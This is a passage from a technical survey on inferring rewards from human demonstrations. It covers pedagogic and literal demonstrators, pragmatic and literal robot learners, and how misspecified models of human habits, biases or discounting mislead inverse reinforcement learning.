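A literal demonstrator takes the two paths to X about equally often, since both arrive equally fast. Someone heading for Y would rarely take the ambiguous path and would take the clear one even less often, so the clear path is stronger evidence for X. The observer's belief in X is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.02), or 96%, after the clear path and 0.43/(0.43 + 0.10), or 81%, after the ambiguous one. Raising these beliefs to the tenth power gives 0.647 and 0.124, so the teacher takes the clear path about 84% of the time.

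One demonstration from this teacher leaves the observer 93% confident in X on average, compared with 80% after one from a literal demonstrator. Measured in log odds, it provides about 1.6 times as much evidence. A teacher with α = 1 is barely better than a literal demonstrator, averaging 81%. In this example, even a determined teacher would save the observer only about a third of the demonstrations, because the teacher can't change the starting cell or the map, and both paths to X were already fairly informative.

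### Two experiments with people

Ho and colleagues tested the model's predictions in two experiments, each with 60 participants recruited online. They assigned participants either to perform a task or to show it to someone else.

The first experiment used a grid with three possible goals. The performing group earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached, and the teaching group earned one that depended on how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, one route showed the goal more clearly than the others did. Each participant had three attempts at each goal. On average, the teaching group took the clearer route in 1.82 of the three attempts and the performing group in 1.05 (p < 0.001, 59 participants analysed), even though every route eventually revealed the goal by ending there.

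The model predicted no difference between the groups for the third goal, but teachers took a path with several changes of direction more often than people who were only performing the task (0.83 times on average, against 0.26). Ho and colleagues suggest that the teachers swerved to show that they were heading directly for that corner.

In the second experiment, the reward depended on the colours of the tiles. Reaching the yellow goal was worth 10 points, and white tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or cost 2 points, which gives eight possible rewards. Participants knew which colours were safe in each round. The teaching group also knew that a learner would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that the learner's points would be added to their own bonus. Because the grid was different, copying the path would not be enough, and the learner needed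 to know which colours were safe.

| Behaviour (58 participants analysed) | Performing | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Revisits to a cell | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 82% | 87% |

Teachers walked across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between colours. This looks pointless to someone who only wants to reach the goal. But someone who only wanted points would be unlikely to keep stepping on orange tiles if each step lost them 2 points, so an observer who evaluates each action separately treats every return to an orange tile as more evidence that orange is safe.

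Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded trajectories to a standard maximum-likelihood IRL algorithm. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from the teaching group's trajectories, even though it did not account for teaching. A planner may therefore get better data just by asking people to teach, without changing the learner.

When Ho and colleagues fitted their model to the teaching group, α was 1 for five of the eight rewards and between 5 and 20 for the others. A teacher with α = 10, as in the two-goal example, is therefore more determined than the fits suggest for most of these tasks. Steps did not reduce the score in this experiment, and the two groups earned about the same number of points (p = 0.80), so the only drawback of teaching was the time it took.

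### What observers learned from the demonstrations

Loops and detours that help an algorithm may confuse a person. To test whether teaching demonstrations help people too, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, showed the 464 trajectories from the coloured-tile experiment to new participants. Each person watched one trajectory and judged whether each of the three colours was safe. Trajectories from the teaching group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5. For example, if 75% of judgements had been correct with literal demonstrations, about 82% would be correct with pedagogic ones. Confidence was also 3.3 points higher on a 100-point scale.

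The 2018 paper also replaced the original model with one in which the teacher weighs points against teaching at every step. The teacher's reward for a step is

R + κ(b′ − b)

where R is the ordinary reward, b and b′ are the learner's belief in the true reward function before and after the step, and κ sets how much the teacher cares about that belief. With κ = 10, a step that raises the learner's belief by 20 percentage points is worth 2 points, just enough to pay for crossing a dangerous tile. Without discounting, the teaching rewards add up to κ times the total change in belief. The teacher therefore gains nothing by confusing the learner and then correcting the mistake. With discounting, the teacher also prefers to convince the learner early.

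This model can produce the repeated visits without listing every possible trajectory in advance. Accounting for the learner's belief significantly improved the fit to the original data for seven of the eight rewards in the teaching group, but for only one in the performing group.

These papers add less to each other because they reuse one dataset. The 2018 study had new observers but no new demonstrators. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) used demonstrations from the same experiment to compare learners, and *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) included these demonstrators and observers again in its first experiment. The evidence that people loop and vary their path to teach a reward therefore comes largely from 58 people on one small grid.

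Demonstrations also stop making sense if they depart too far from the ordinary task. In *Communicating through Acting*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues filmed 30 gestures, such as drinking from a mug, in three settings: with the object in the actress's hand, untouched on the table within reach, or absent. Thirty students rated each action from 1 to 7 for how communicative it looked.

| Setting | Communicative rating | Intended action identified |
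|---|---|---|
| Object in hand | 4.23 | 98% |
| Object within reach but untouched | 5.29 | 85% |
| No object | 3.87 | 42% |

An action looked most like communication when people recognised its purpose but saw that the action wasn't achieving it. Someone who loops over coloured tiles on the way to a visible goal plausibly gives a similar impression. The study measured only whether people noticed an attempt to communicate, not whether they learned a reward from it.

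### Teaching at a cost

The second experiment in *Communication in Action* had 80 new demonstrators, who lost points if they behaved informatively. Players lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes moved the player two cells instead of one, which could carry the player over a red tile. Strong jumpers moved the player two cells three times in four, and weak jumpers one time in four. Demonstrators knew which kind they had. In the teaching group, a partner had to work out from watching whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and the demonstrator won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

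A demonstrator can show how strong the jumpers are by using them repeatedly in safe places, where the observer can count the long jumps. Trying to jump over a red tile is another clue. The attempt carries an expected penalty of 2.5 points with a strong jumper and 7.5 with a weak one, so someone who takes the risk probably knows that the jumper is strong. The observer can infer this even if the demonstrator lands on the red tile.

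Teachers made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the performing group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. A teacher whose observers could only count outcomes would have no reason to take risky jumps, so these teachers apparently expected observers to reason about their intentions. They accepted a small loss for a better chance of a much larger gain, like the human who makes one paperclip and one staple.

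The jumps also helped viewers. When 320 new participants watched the recordings, pedagogic demonstrations more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. The demonstrators were teaching the dynamics rather than the reward, which suggests that people can use demonstrations to teach either one. This is useful for a learner that has to discover both.

People do not always teach this way when they have the chance. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, paired participants in a game where a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot towards valuable objects and away from harmful ones. The learner had to work out how an object's value depended on its colour and shape. After each round, some teachers replayed the same level while the learner watched. The teacher's score in the replay didn't count, so a teacher could have picked up a single object to show its value, or a harmful one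 as a warning.

Most of these teachers simply played for the highest score. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of people who played alone and could see every object's value (p = 0.35). Sumers and colleagues also looked at the rounds in which teachers played imperfectly and found no clear teaching strategy there either.

| Condition | Learner's mean final score |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 59 |
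| Demonstrations, teacher sees colours and shapes | 98 |
| Demonstrations, teacher sees only values | 105 |
| Written messages, teacher sees colours and shapes | 100 |
| Written messages, teacher sees only values | 59 |
| Player sees the values directly | 168 |

Literal demonstrations still closed roughly 40% of the gap between learning without a teacher and knowing the values, and they worked even when the teacher couldn't see the features that the learner had to use. Written messages were useless in that case. But when teachers could see the colours and shapes, their messages were better than demonstrations at conveying that a particular combination, such as a pink circle, was the most valuable. When a teacher just picks up a pink circle, the learner can't tell whether the colour, the shape or both made it valuable.

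The time limit may explain why these teachers behaved so differently from those on the coloured tiles. Eight seconds was only enough to visit one of the four clusters of objects, with little time for a detour. In the coloured-tile experiment, people could walk around for as long as they liked. A planner who wants pedagogic demonstrations should therefore ask for them and also allow enough time.

### Choosing which demonstration to give

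The demonstrators described so far mostly shaped a path from a given start. The set-cover method shows that choosing the start can reduce the number of demonstrations far more, but people find this difficult. Cakmak and Lopes assigned 80 people to the four navigation tasks from their study of algorithmic teaching, 20 to each. Participants clicked on a starting cell and the software drew the best path from there, so the results depend only on which starts they chose and, in two of the tasks, how many demonstrations they gave. The best teacher would win $4.

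Half of the participants were asked only to choose the most informative paths. The other half also received a short explanation of the idea behind the algorithm. They were told to show every type of terrain and to choose places where the robot had several good alternatives, because the robot learns little from a path if the alternatives are obviously bad.

| Task | Optimal teachers, unaided | Optimal teachers, guided | Weights left, unaided | Weights left, guided | Weights left, algorithm |
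|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Dark terrain costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Two equal treasures | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
| One treasure worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

Five of 40 people found an optimal set of demonstrations without guidance, compared with 17 of 40 with it. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.003 in a chi-square test on the totals). In every task, guidance also reduced the average share of weights that the demonstrations left possible, but the reduction was statistically significant only in the task that heavily penalized dark terrain.

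On average, people still fell far short of the algorithm. Some assumed that the longest path was the most informative. Others started too close to the goal, where there was nothing to decide, or gave too few demonstrations. These mistakes are understandable, since finding a useful starting point requires calculating how close the best route is to the second best.

*Showing versus Doing* conflicts with Cakmak and Lopes's results less than it seems to, because the two studies used different baselines. *Showing versus Doing* compared teachers with people who were simply performing the task, while Cakmak and Lopes compared them with a near-optimal algorithm. People who are teaching can be clearly more informative than people who are only performing the task and still fall well short of the best possible teacher.

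Practice with feedback may narrow this gap. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, asked 20 novices to teach a robot arm by scoring its moves with a slider. Each lesson had eight scored moves, the fewest from which the robot could learn the skill. Half of the novices trained with a second bar that showed the ideal score next to their own. This guidance improved the robot's performance by 89% on reaching a point, the skill used in training, and by 70% on reaching a line, for which nobody had received guidance.

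Part of this improvement probably came from learning the reward rather than learning to teach. The ideal scores penalised large moves so heavily that in one exercise the largest move received the lowest score, even though it landed exactly on the target. A novice would be unlikely to guess this, and the same penalty applied when the robot had to reach a line. Each group also had only ten participants, and they gave scores instead of demonstrations. The experiment shows that a short course can make people better at supplying a small dataset, but not that they would learn to choose more informative trajectories.

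## Whether the learner should assume it is being taught

If people sometimes shape their demonstrations to teach, a learner can interpret them in two ways. A literal learner assumes the person is just doing the task. A pragmatic learner assumes the person chose the demonstration to teach it, so it also draws conclusions from what the person did not show.

Milli and Dragan illustrate the difference with a lawn. A person can reach her destination equally well over the pavement or the grass, and a robot has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is forbidden, everyone keeps to the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal person walks on the grass half the time, while a pedagogic person always does, to show the robot that it is allowed.

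Suppose the robot starts out giving equal odds to grass being allowed or forbidden, then sees the person keep to the pavement. A literal learner reasons that the person was certain to do this if grass is forbidden and 50% likely to if it is allowed, so it lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. A pragmatic learner lowers it to zero, because it assumes a teacher would have used the grass if that were allowed.

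If the person was teaching, the pragmatic learner has the right answer after one demonstration. The literal learner would need five before its belief in "allowed" fell below 5%, because each walk along the pavement halves the odds. But if the person was just walking and grass is allowed, the pragmatic learner has a 50% chance of wrongly becoming certain that grass is forbidden. Even a later walk across the grass could not correct this error, because the learner has already ruled out "allowed".

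### The case for a pragmatic learner

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, work out how a teacher and a pragmatic learner should behave when each expects the other to reason this way. They use the cooperative game in which only the human knows the shared reward. Leaving out the robot's own action, the human's chance of choosing action a is proportional to

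exp(Q(s, b, a; R)/β)

where b is the robot's current belief. Q is the total that the pair can expect after the action, allowing for how the action will change that belief. The robot uses the same formula as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. This is circular, because Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action, and the right interpretation depends on Q. A solution is a pair of strategies that fit each other, which Fisac and colleagues call a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. They compute it by working backwards from the end of the task.

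In the test, a human and a robot cook together. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. Only the robot can purée or toast. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. The pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach. The literal robot sees the same actions but does not infer the recipe.

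With four recipes and a robot that starts with no preference among them, the pairs succeeded at these rates:

| Human's temperature | Literal human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| Error-free | 71% | 100% |

Both partners change from one column to the other, so the table doesn't show how well a pragmatic robot would work with a literal human. There may also be several equilibria. If a human can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object, "red means blue" works as well as "red means red", provided both partners adopt it. A robot that settled on the reverse convention would bring most people the wrong object.

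Brown and Niekum build the assumption into Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Their learner, BIO-IRL, multiplies the usual likelihood of the demonstrations D by

exp(−λ · gap(D, R))

For each candidate reward R, the learner uses the set-cover method to find the demonstrations a good teacher of R would have given. The gap measures the difference in informativeness between the actual demonstrations and the same number of these. The constant λ expresses how confident the learner is that someone is teaching it, and λ = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian learning.

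Suppose a learner in the six-cell grid sees one trajectory, starting at the bottom right, which fits both (−1, −4) and (−1, −2). A good teacher of (−1, −4) would have started at the top right, where one trajectory is enough. A teacher of (−1, −2) needs two trajectories, one from the top right and one from the bottom row, so starting at the bottom right is a sensible first choice. A learner that assumes it is being taught should therefore lean towards (−1, −2). But if the start was random, it carries no information about the weights, so the learner would have no reason to lean that way.

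Brown and Niekum tested BIO-IRL on a simulated ball-sorting task. A ball started at one of 36 positions on a table and had to go into one of four corner bins, and the reward depended on the bin. Across 50 random rewards, BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than the ordinary Bayesian learner. But the set-cover method had also generated the demonstrations, so the simulated teacher matched the learner's assumption almost perfectly.

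*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) uses "pragmatic" in a different sense. Two simulated robots arrange three blocks into any of 35 configurations. The pragmatic learner earns an extra reward whenever it can infer from its own movements which goal it was pursuing. This trains it to behave differently for different goals, which helps because it uses its own policy to interpret the teacher. The pedagogic teacher trains in the same way.

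| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 per goal | Goals inferred, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 31% | 50% | 75% |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 76% |
| Pedagogic, literal | 50% | 63% | 80% |
| Pedagogic, pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 85% |

The extra training helped most when demonstrations were scarce, and it helped even with a naive teacher. The technique is therefore promising, but these results are not evidence that the learner should assume the demonstrator is teaching.

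### Why Milli and Dragan favour the literal learner

All these results pair a pragmatic learner with a demonstrator that suits it. Milli and Dragan ask what happens when the learner is wrong about the person. Write U(person, learner) for the payoff that the two share. They prove that, in any game with a shared payoff,

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

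The proof takes one step for each inequality.

1. The pragmatic learner is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so no other learner does better with her.
2. The pedagogic person adapts her behaviour to a literal learner, so the pair does at least as well as if she had behaved literally. She only has to improve on literal behaviour, not find the best possible demonstration.
3. The literal learner is the best response to a literal person, so a pragmatic learner cannot do better with him.

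The lawn gives a numerical example if the robot has an errand of its own. Suppose that a shortcut over the grass is worth 8 points if allowed and costs 8 if forbidden, the pavement is worth 0, and the robot can ask someone first for 2 points. After seeing a person keep to the pavement, a literal learner asks, because a one-third chance of gaining 8 is worth more than 2. A pragmatic learner takes the pavement without asking. Both take the shortcut after seeing someone on the grass. If grass is allowed half the time, the average payoffs are:

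| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic learner | 4 | 2 |
| Literal learner | 3 | 2.5 |

The values 4, 3, 2.5 and 2 follow the ranking. The literal learner also has the better worst case, and the last inequality guarantees this in every such game.

However, the ranking compares two mismatched pairs with different people, and a designer chooses only the learner, so the ranking does not settle which learner to build. Here, treating a teacher as literal loses 1 point, while treating a literal person as a teacher loses 0.5. The pragmatic learner is therefore better on average if more than a third of people teach. In general, the break-even share of teachers is the pragmatic learner's loss with literal people divided by the sum of that loss and its gain with teachers.

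### The test on people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan then ran both learners on demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which some people performed a task and others taught it. Each learner had to pick the true reward from eight candidates. The models of literal and pedagogic behaviour used the parameters that best matched these same people, which should have favoured the pragmatic learner.

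As the theory predicts, the pragmatic learner was significantly less accurate with literal people than the literal learner was with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal learner was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one when both learned from people who were teaching. This difference was not significant, so the data do not show that a literal learner is better for teachers, but the pragmatic learner did not have the expected advantage. With simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic learner was more accurate.

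One reason is that some people in the teaching group behaved literally. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the performing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest simply did the task, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's barely changed.

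In another model, each person mixes the two kinds of behaviour from one action to the next. An even mixture fitted the whole teaching group best, but individuals varied widely. The pragmatic learner was 97% accurate when the simulation used the even mixture for everyone, but 90% accurate when it used each person's own mixture.

Even at 90%, the pragmatic learner would have beaten the literal one, so people must have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways that harmed the pragmatic learner more. Milli and Dragan could not identify these departures, but they consider robustness to them the main reason to prefer a literal learner.

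### A better prediction can lead to a worse inference

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pragmatic learner a more accurate model of people did not improve its inferences. They gave it the mixture model, which predicted the teaching group's behaviour far better than either pure model. They use a small example to explain how a model can predict behaviour better without improving the learner's inferences.

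There are two possible rewards, A and B, and three possible behaviours, x, y and z. In nine observations, people with reward A chose x twice and y once, while people with reward B chose y twice and z four times. Two models assign these probabilities:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Reward B, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Reward B, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

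The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly. It gives the nine behaviours a probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, four times the second model's (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵.

Now let a learner infer the reward from each behaviour, starting with even odds. Under both models, x proves A and z proves B, so only the three observations of y matter. The first model considers y equally likely under either reward, so the learner gives the true reward a probability of 1/2 each time, and the product is 1/8. Under the second model, y points to B with a probability of 2/3. The learner gives the truth 1/3 once and 2/3 twice, for a product of (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or 0.148. This is higher than 1/8, so the model that predicts worse infers better. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would give 8/81 and defeat their claim, but their own data contain only two such observations.)

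The example relies on a prior that doesn't match the data. Reward B accounts for six of the nine observations, but the learner starts with even odds. If it started with a probability of 2/3 for B, the first model would also score 4/27. The second model does well because its error about behaviour happens to offset the error in the prior. A mismatched prior cannot be what went wrong in the coloured-tile experiment, where each of the eight rewards occurred equally often.

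A model can still predict behavior better without inferring rewards better, because much of its predictive score can come from details unrelated to the reward. For example, a model that included people's tendency to keep to the left would predict their paths better, but it might still give the wrong reason for their stepping on an orange tile. Designers could fit the model directly for accurate inferences, but this is harder because every evaluation has to consider all the candidate rewards.

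### Replies from later work

Lazarski and Fisac (2026) argue in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks remain, and the human places one, then the robot places the other. Shape A needs both at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

A literal human who wants B is equally likely to start with either block, so a block at the side is only twice as likely under A as under B. If the robot's initial belief in A is b, the side block raises it only to 2b/(1 + b), however careful the human is. When b is below one third, this is below one half, and the robot completes B. Starting with the top block also leads to B, so a human who wants A cannot get it. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have placed the top block to avoid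 confusion, so it takes the side block as a clear request for A. The human loses nothing by signalling, because either block is a correct first move for B.

Lazarski and Fisac correctly argue that this makes the pragmatic robot more responsive whether or not its model of the human is accurate, but a more responsive robot can still build the wrong thing. Suppose the robot knows that 20% of people want A. The literal robot always builds B, so it is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right with pedagogic people but only 60% of the time with literal ones, because half of the literal people who want B start with the side block. It does better overall only if more than half of people are pedagogic. If only 1% wanted A, about 98% would have to be pedagogic. The argument is more persuasive when the robot's initial belief is unreliable, or when people use the robot often enough to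 learn how it responds. Lazarski and Fisac did not test the method on people.

Experiments on program synthesis, in which a computer infers a program from examples, do include people. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) explains its method with a row of four cells. If a person marks the two middle cells as part of a line segment, four segments fit, and a literal learner gives each a probability of 25%. A pragmatic learner gives 31% to the segment that covers only those two cells, because a person with a longer segment in mind would often have marked its ends.

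In one study, 48 people placed symbols on a grid until a robot could reproduce a whole pattern. They needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 3.22), and 77% found the pragmatic robot easier to use. With the literal robot, people had to add symbols to show where the pattern stopped. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2023) reports a similar advantage when people gave example strings to convey a text-matching rule. They succeeded in 94% of cases with a learner derived from pragmatic reasoning and 66% with a literal one.

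These results conflict with Milli and Dragan's less than they seem to. The only purpose of placing a symbol was to inform the robot, so nearly everyone was teaching. People also saw the robot's guess after each symbol and could correct a misreading with the next one. But someone demonstrating a household task is also trying to get it done, and may never find out what the robot concluded.

### What to do when unsure

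If a designer doesn't know whether people will teach, a literal learner is the safer default because its worst case is better and it still benefits from people who do teach. In the test on human data, a literal learner paired with people who were teaching was the most accurate of the four combinations.

The designer can then make teaching easier without changing how the learner interprets it. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027), which appeared in August 2026, studies a learner that takes each comparison between two options at face value. In simulations, the learner needed about 1.6 comparisons per reward feature when it chose them itself, and 0.8 when a teacher who knew both the reward and the learner's beliefs chose them. Four teachers who took turns without seeing one another's lessons needed 1.1, because they repeated things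 the learner already knew. When the learner began each turn by telling the next teacher something the teacher probably didn't realise it knew, the figure fell to 0.95.

They also asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with a simulated co-teacher. Compared with no statements, such statements significantly improved the robot's final estimate of the reward, but the effect was small (0.30 standard deviations). In the rounds that the human participants taught, the statements were not significantly better than a plain summary of the robot's beliefs.

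The learner can also infer both the reward and whether the person is teaching. In the lawn example, a learner that gives teaching a 50% chance would lower its belief in "allowed" to 20% after seeing someone keep to the pavement, compared with 33% for the literal learner and zero for the pragmatic one. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) supports this approach for spoken advice. A pragmatic listener who overestimated how far ahead the speaker was thinking did worse than a literal one. A listener who inferred how far ahead the speaker was thinking, together with the reward, drew more cautious conclusions but avoided that risk.

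The learner must also be willing to drop the assumption that it is being taught. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested language models on instructions from a speaker who meant only what she literally said. When feedback suggested that reading more into her words was probably a mistake, Claude still did so in 92% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%.

A designer who still wants a pragmatic learner should first ask some of the intended users to demonstrate rewards that the designer already knows, then count how often each learner recovers them. A good fit to the users' behaviour is not enough, as the mixture model showed. The designer can then calculate the break-even share from the pragmatic learner's gain with users who are teaching and its loss with users who are simply doing the task. If the pragmatic learner does better overall, it should still assign some probability to the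 person not teaching, so that a later walk across the grass can correct it.

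## Allowing for a demonstrator who makes mistakes

A learner can misread a demonstration by mistaking a performer for a teacher or an error for a preference. How much harm the second mistake does depends on whether the demonstrator's errors are random and whether the learner knows what causes them.

Random errors of a known size only slow the learner down. Suppose a learner on the six-cell grid sees only first moves from the top right, and grey really is costly. Starting from even odds between "costly grey" and "colour-blind", it needs about 11 moves to become 99% confident of "costly grey" if β is 1, and about 41 if β is 2. Each move from a noisier expert is weaker evidence, but the learner's model already allows for the errors, so they average out.

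### A habit that looks like a preference

Systematic errors don't average out. Suppose a woman can walk home by a short route or through a park, which takes five minutes longer. Each extra minute lowers her reward by 0.2, and the park itself adds nothing to it. On 80% of days she goes through the park out of habit. On the other days she chooses with β = 1 and goes through the park 27% of the time. Overall, she goes through the park on 85% of her walks.

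A learner is given the value of the demonstrator's time and must estimate v, the value she places on the park. If it assumes she is a noisy expert without habits, it sets v − 1 equal to the logarithm of 0.854/0.146, which gives v = 2.8. This estimate implies that she would walk almost 14 extra minutes to pass through the park.

| Demonstrator and learner | Estimate of v with unlimited data | Walks needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
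|---|---|---|
| No habit, and the learner assumes none | 0 | 20 |
| Habit, and the learner knows its strength | 0 | 323 |
| Habit, but the learner assumes none | 2.8 | 32 |

A learner whose model includes the habit can recover the true value, but it needs 16 times as many walks as it would without the habit, because only one walk in five reflects a choice and the learner can't identify which ones. A learner whose model omits the habit appears to reach the same precision after 32 walks. After ten, the odds are typically about 1,800 to 1 in favour of 2.8 over the true value of zero. After 10,000, its 95% interval runs from 2.71 to 2.82. If she moved to a house where the park route took 12 extra minutes, this learner would still recommend it, leaving her 2.4 worse off per walk.

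### Separating what people want from how they plan

A more flexible learner could try to infer the habit and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't support this. They describe a person as a pair: a reward, and a planner that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour, and many pairs produce the same behaviour. Here are five for the woman in the example:

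| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To save time | Follows her habit on 80% of days |
| To save time, but also to see the park, which is worth 2.8 | Chooses noisily but without habits |
| Nothing | Takes these routes whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does each day | Takes whatever is most rewarding at that moment |
| To spend as much time walking as possible | Does what the habitual planner would do for someone who wanted to save time |

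The last row reverses both the reward and the planner of the first row, and the two reversals cancel. Similarly, an expert who avoids the grey cell because it carries a penalty behaves exactly like one who likes grey cells and always picks the worst available action.

More demonstrations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows the person's behaviour in every situation. Extra environments can reduce the ambiguity that remains when the expert is optimal, but they don't necessarily help when the demonstrator makes mistakes. If any reward is possible, then for any policy a machine follows on the person's behalf, there is some reward under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

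Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reveal what the demonstrator wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The pair in which she wants nothing is almost that simple, because its planner is just a copy of the behaviour. The pair in which she wants to do exactly what she does is almost that simple too. Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs.

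The correct pair is probably more complicated, because it has to specify details such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity would then count against it. Armstrong and Mindermann present the correct pair's greater complexity as a conjecture, and their proofs about the other pairs require a programming language in which a short program can copy a behaviour or reverse a sign. But the problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture.

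### What the learner can add

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone can't supply. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. The standard noise model is also a normative assumption. Under this model, people take better actions more often, which rules out the reversed pair.

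Evidence other than behaviour can help too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls in a poker game with a hand that loses only if Bob holds four tens. She may want the money and think that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. The two rewards are opposites. If Alice were a program, its code could show which reward she had, because one version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was high, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call when it was low. Even then, someone reading the code has to assume that the variables mean what their names suggest. Similarly, asking the woman about the park requires the learner to assume that she knows her own preferences and reports them correctly.

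A learner may also do well with only partial knowledge of the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and optimism. A learner that wrongly treated them as noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. A learner that knew the type of bias, but not its exact strength, often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

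In the walking example, a learner that thinks habit governs 70% of the walks instead of 80% estimates the park's value at 1.05, much closer to zero than 2.8. But a learner that thinks habit governs 85% of them estimates it at −2.7, almost as large an error in the other direction.

The learner could try to estimate the demonstrator's bias from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the bias and the reward in separate steps, but they ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

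### When a known bias makes behaviour more informative

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more than a perfectly rational one if the learner has the right model of the bias. In one of their simulations, a driver could merge between two cars or overtake by going off the road. The four possible rewards differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged under all four, while one who planned only three steps ahead overtook when speed mattered enough.

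The learner typically gave the true reward a probability of 50% after watching the short-sighted driver, but only 25% after watching the far-sighted one, which is no better than guessing among the four possible rewards. In small random problems, every type of bias tested except a distorted perception of gains and losses improved inference at some strength. However, all the demonstrators were simulated, and the learner knew the exact type and strength of their biases.

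### How accurate the model has to be

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the model of the expert are harmless when data are unlimited. A learner that assumes a perfect expert tolerates no such errors. One that uses the standard noise model finds a reward with the right optimal policies, whatever the pattern of the noise, as long as the expert takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. The woman in the example doesn't meet this condition, because she takes the worse route most often.

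To rank all policies correctly, and not just identify the best ones, the learner needs a noise model that is correct in everything except possibly its temperature. Even then, the ranking is guaranteed only in the expert's own environment. If the woman had no habit and the learner set β to 2 instead of 1, it would correctly infer that she prefers the short route but wrongly infer that she dislikes the park.

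Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics can do much more damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in opposite order. The learned reward can be about 0.5 from the true reward however small the error in the discount factor is.

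Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.91. The learner could add shaping with a potential of 1,000 for one state without changing how well the reward fits. But the shaping cancels only at 0.91, so at 0.9 it leaves a false bonus of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for entering that state. A learner restricted to a few known features may be unable to represent the shaped reward. Skalse and Abate agree that a restriction could remove the problem, provided it doesn't also exclude the true reward.

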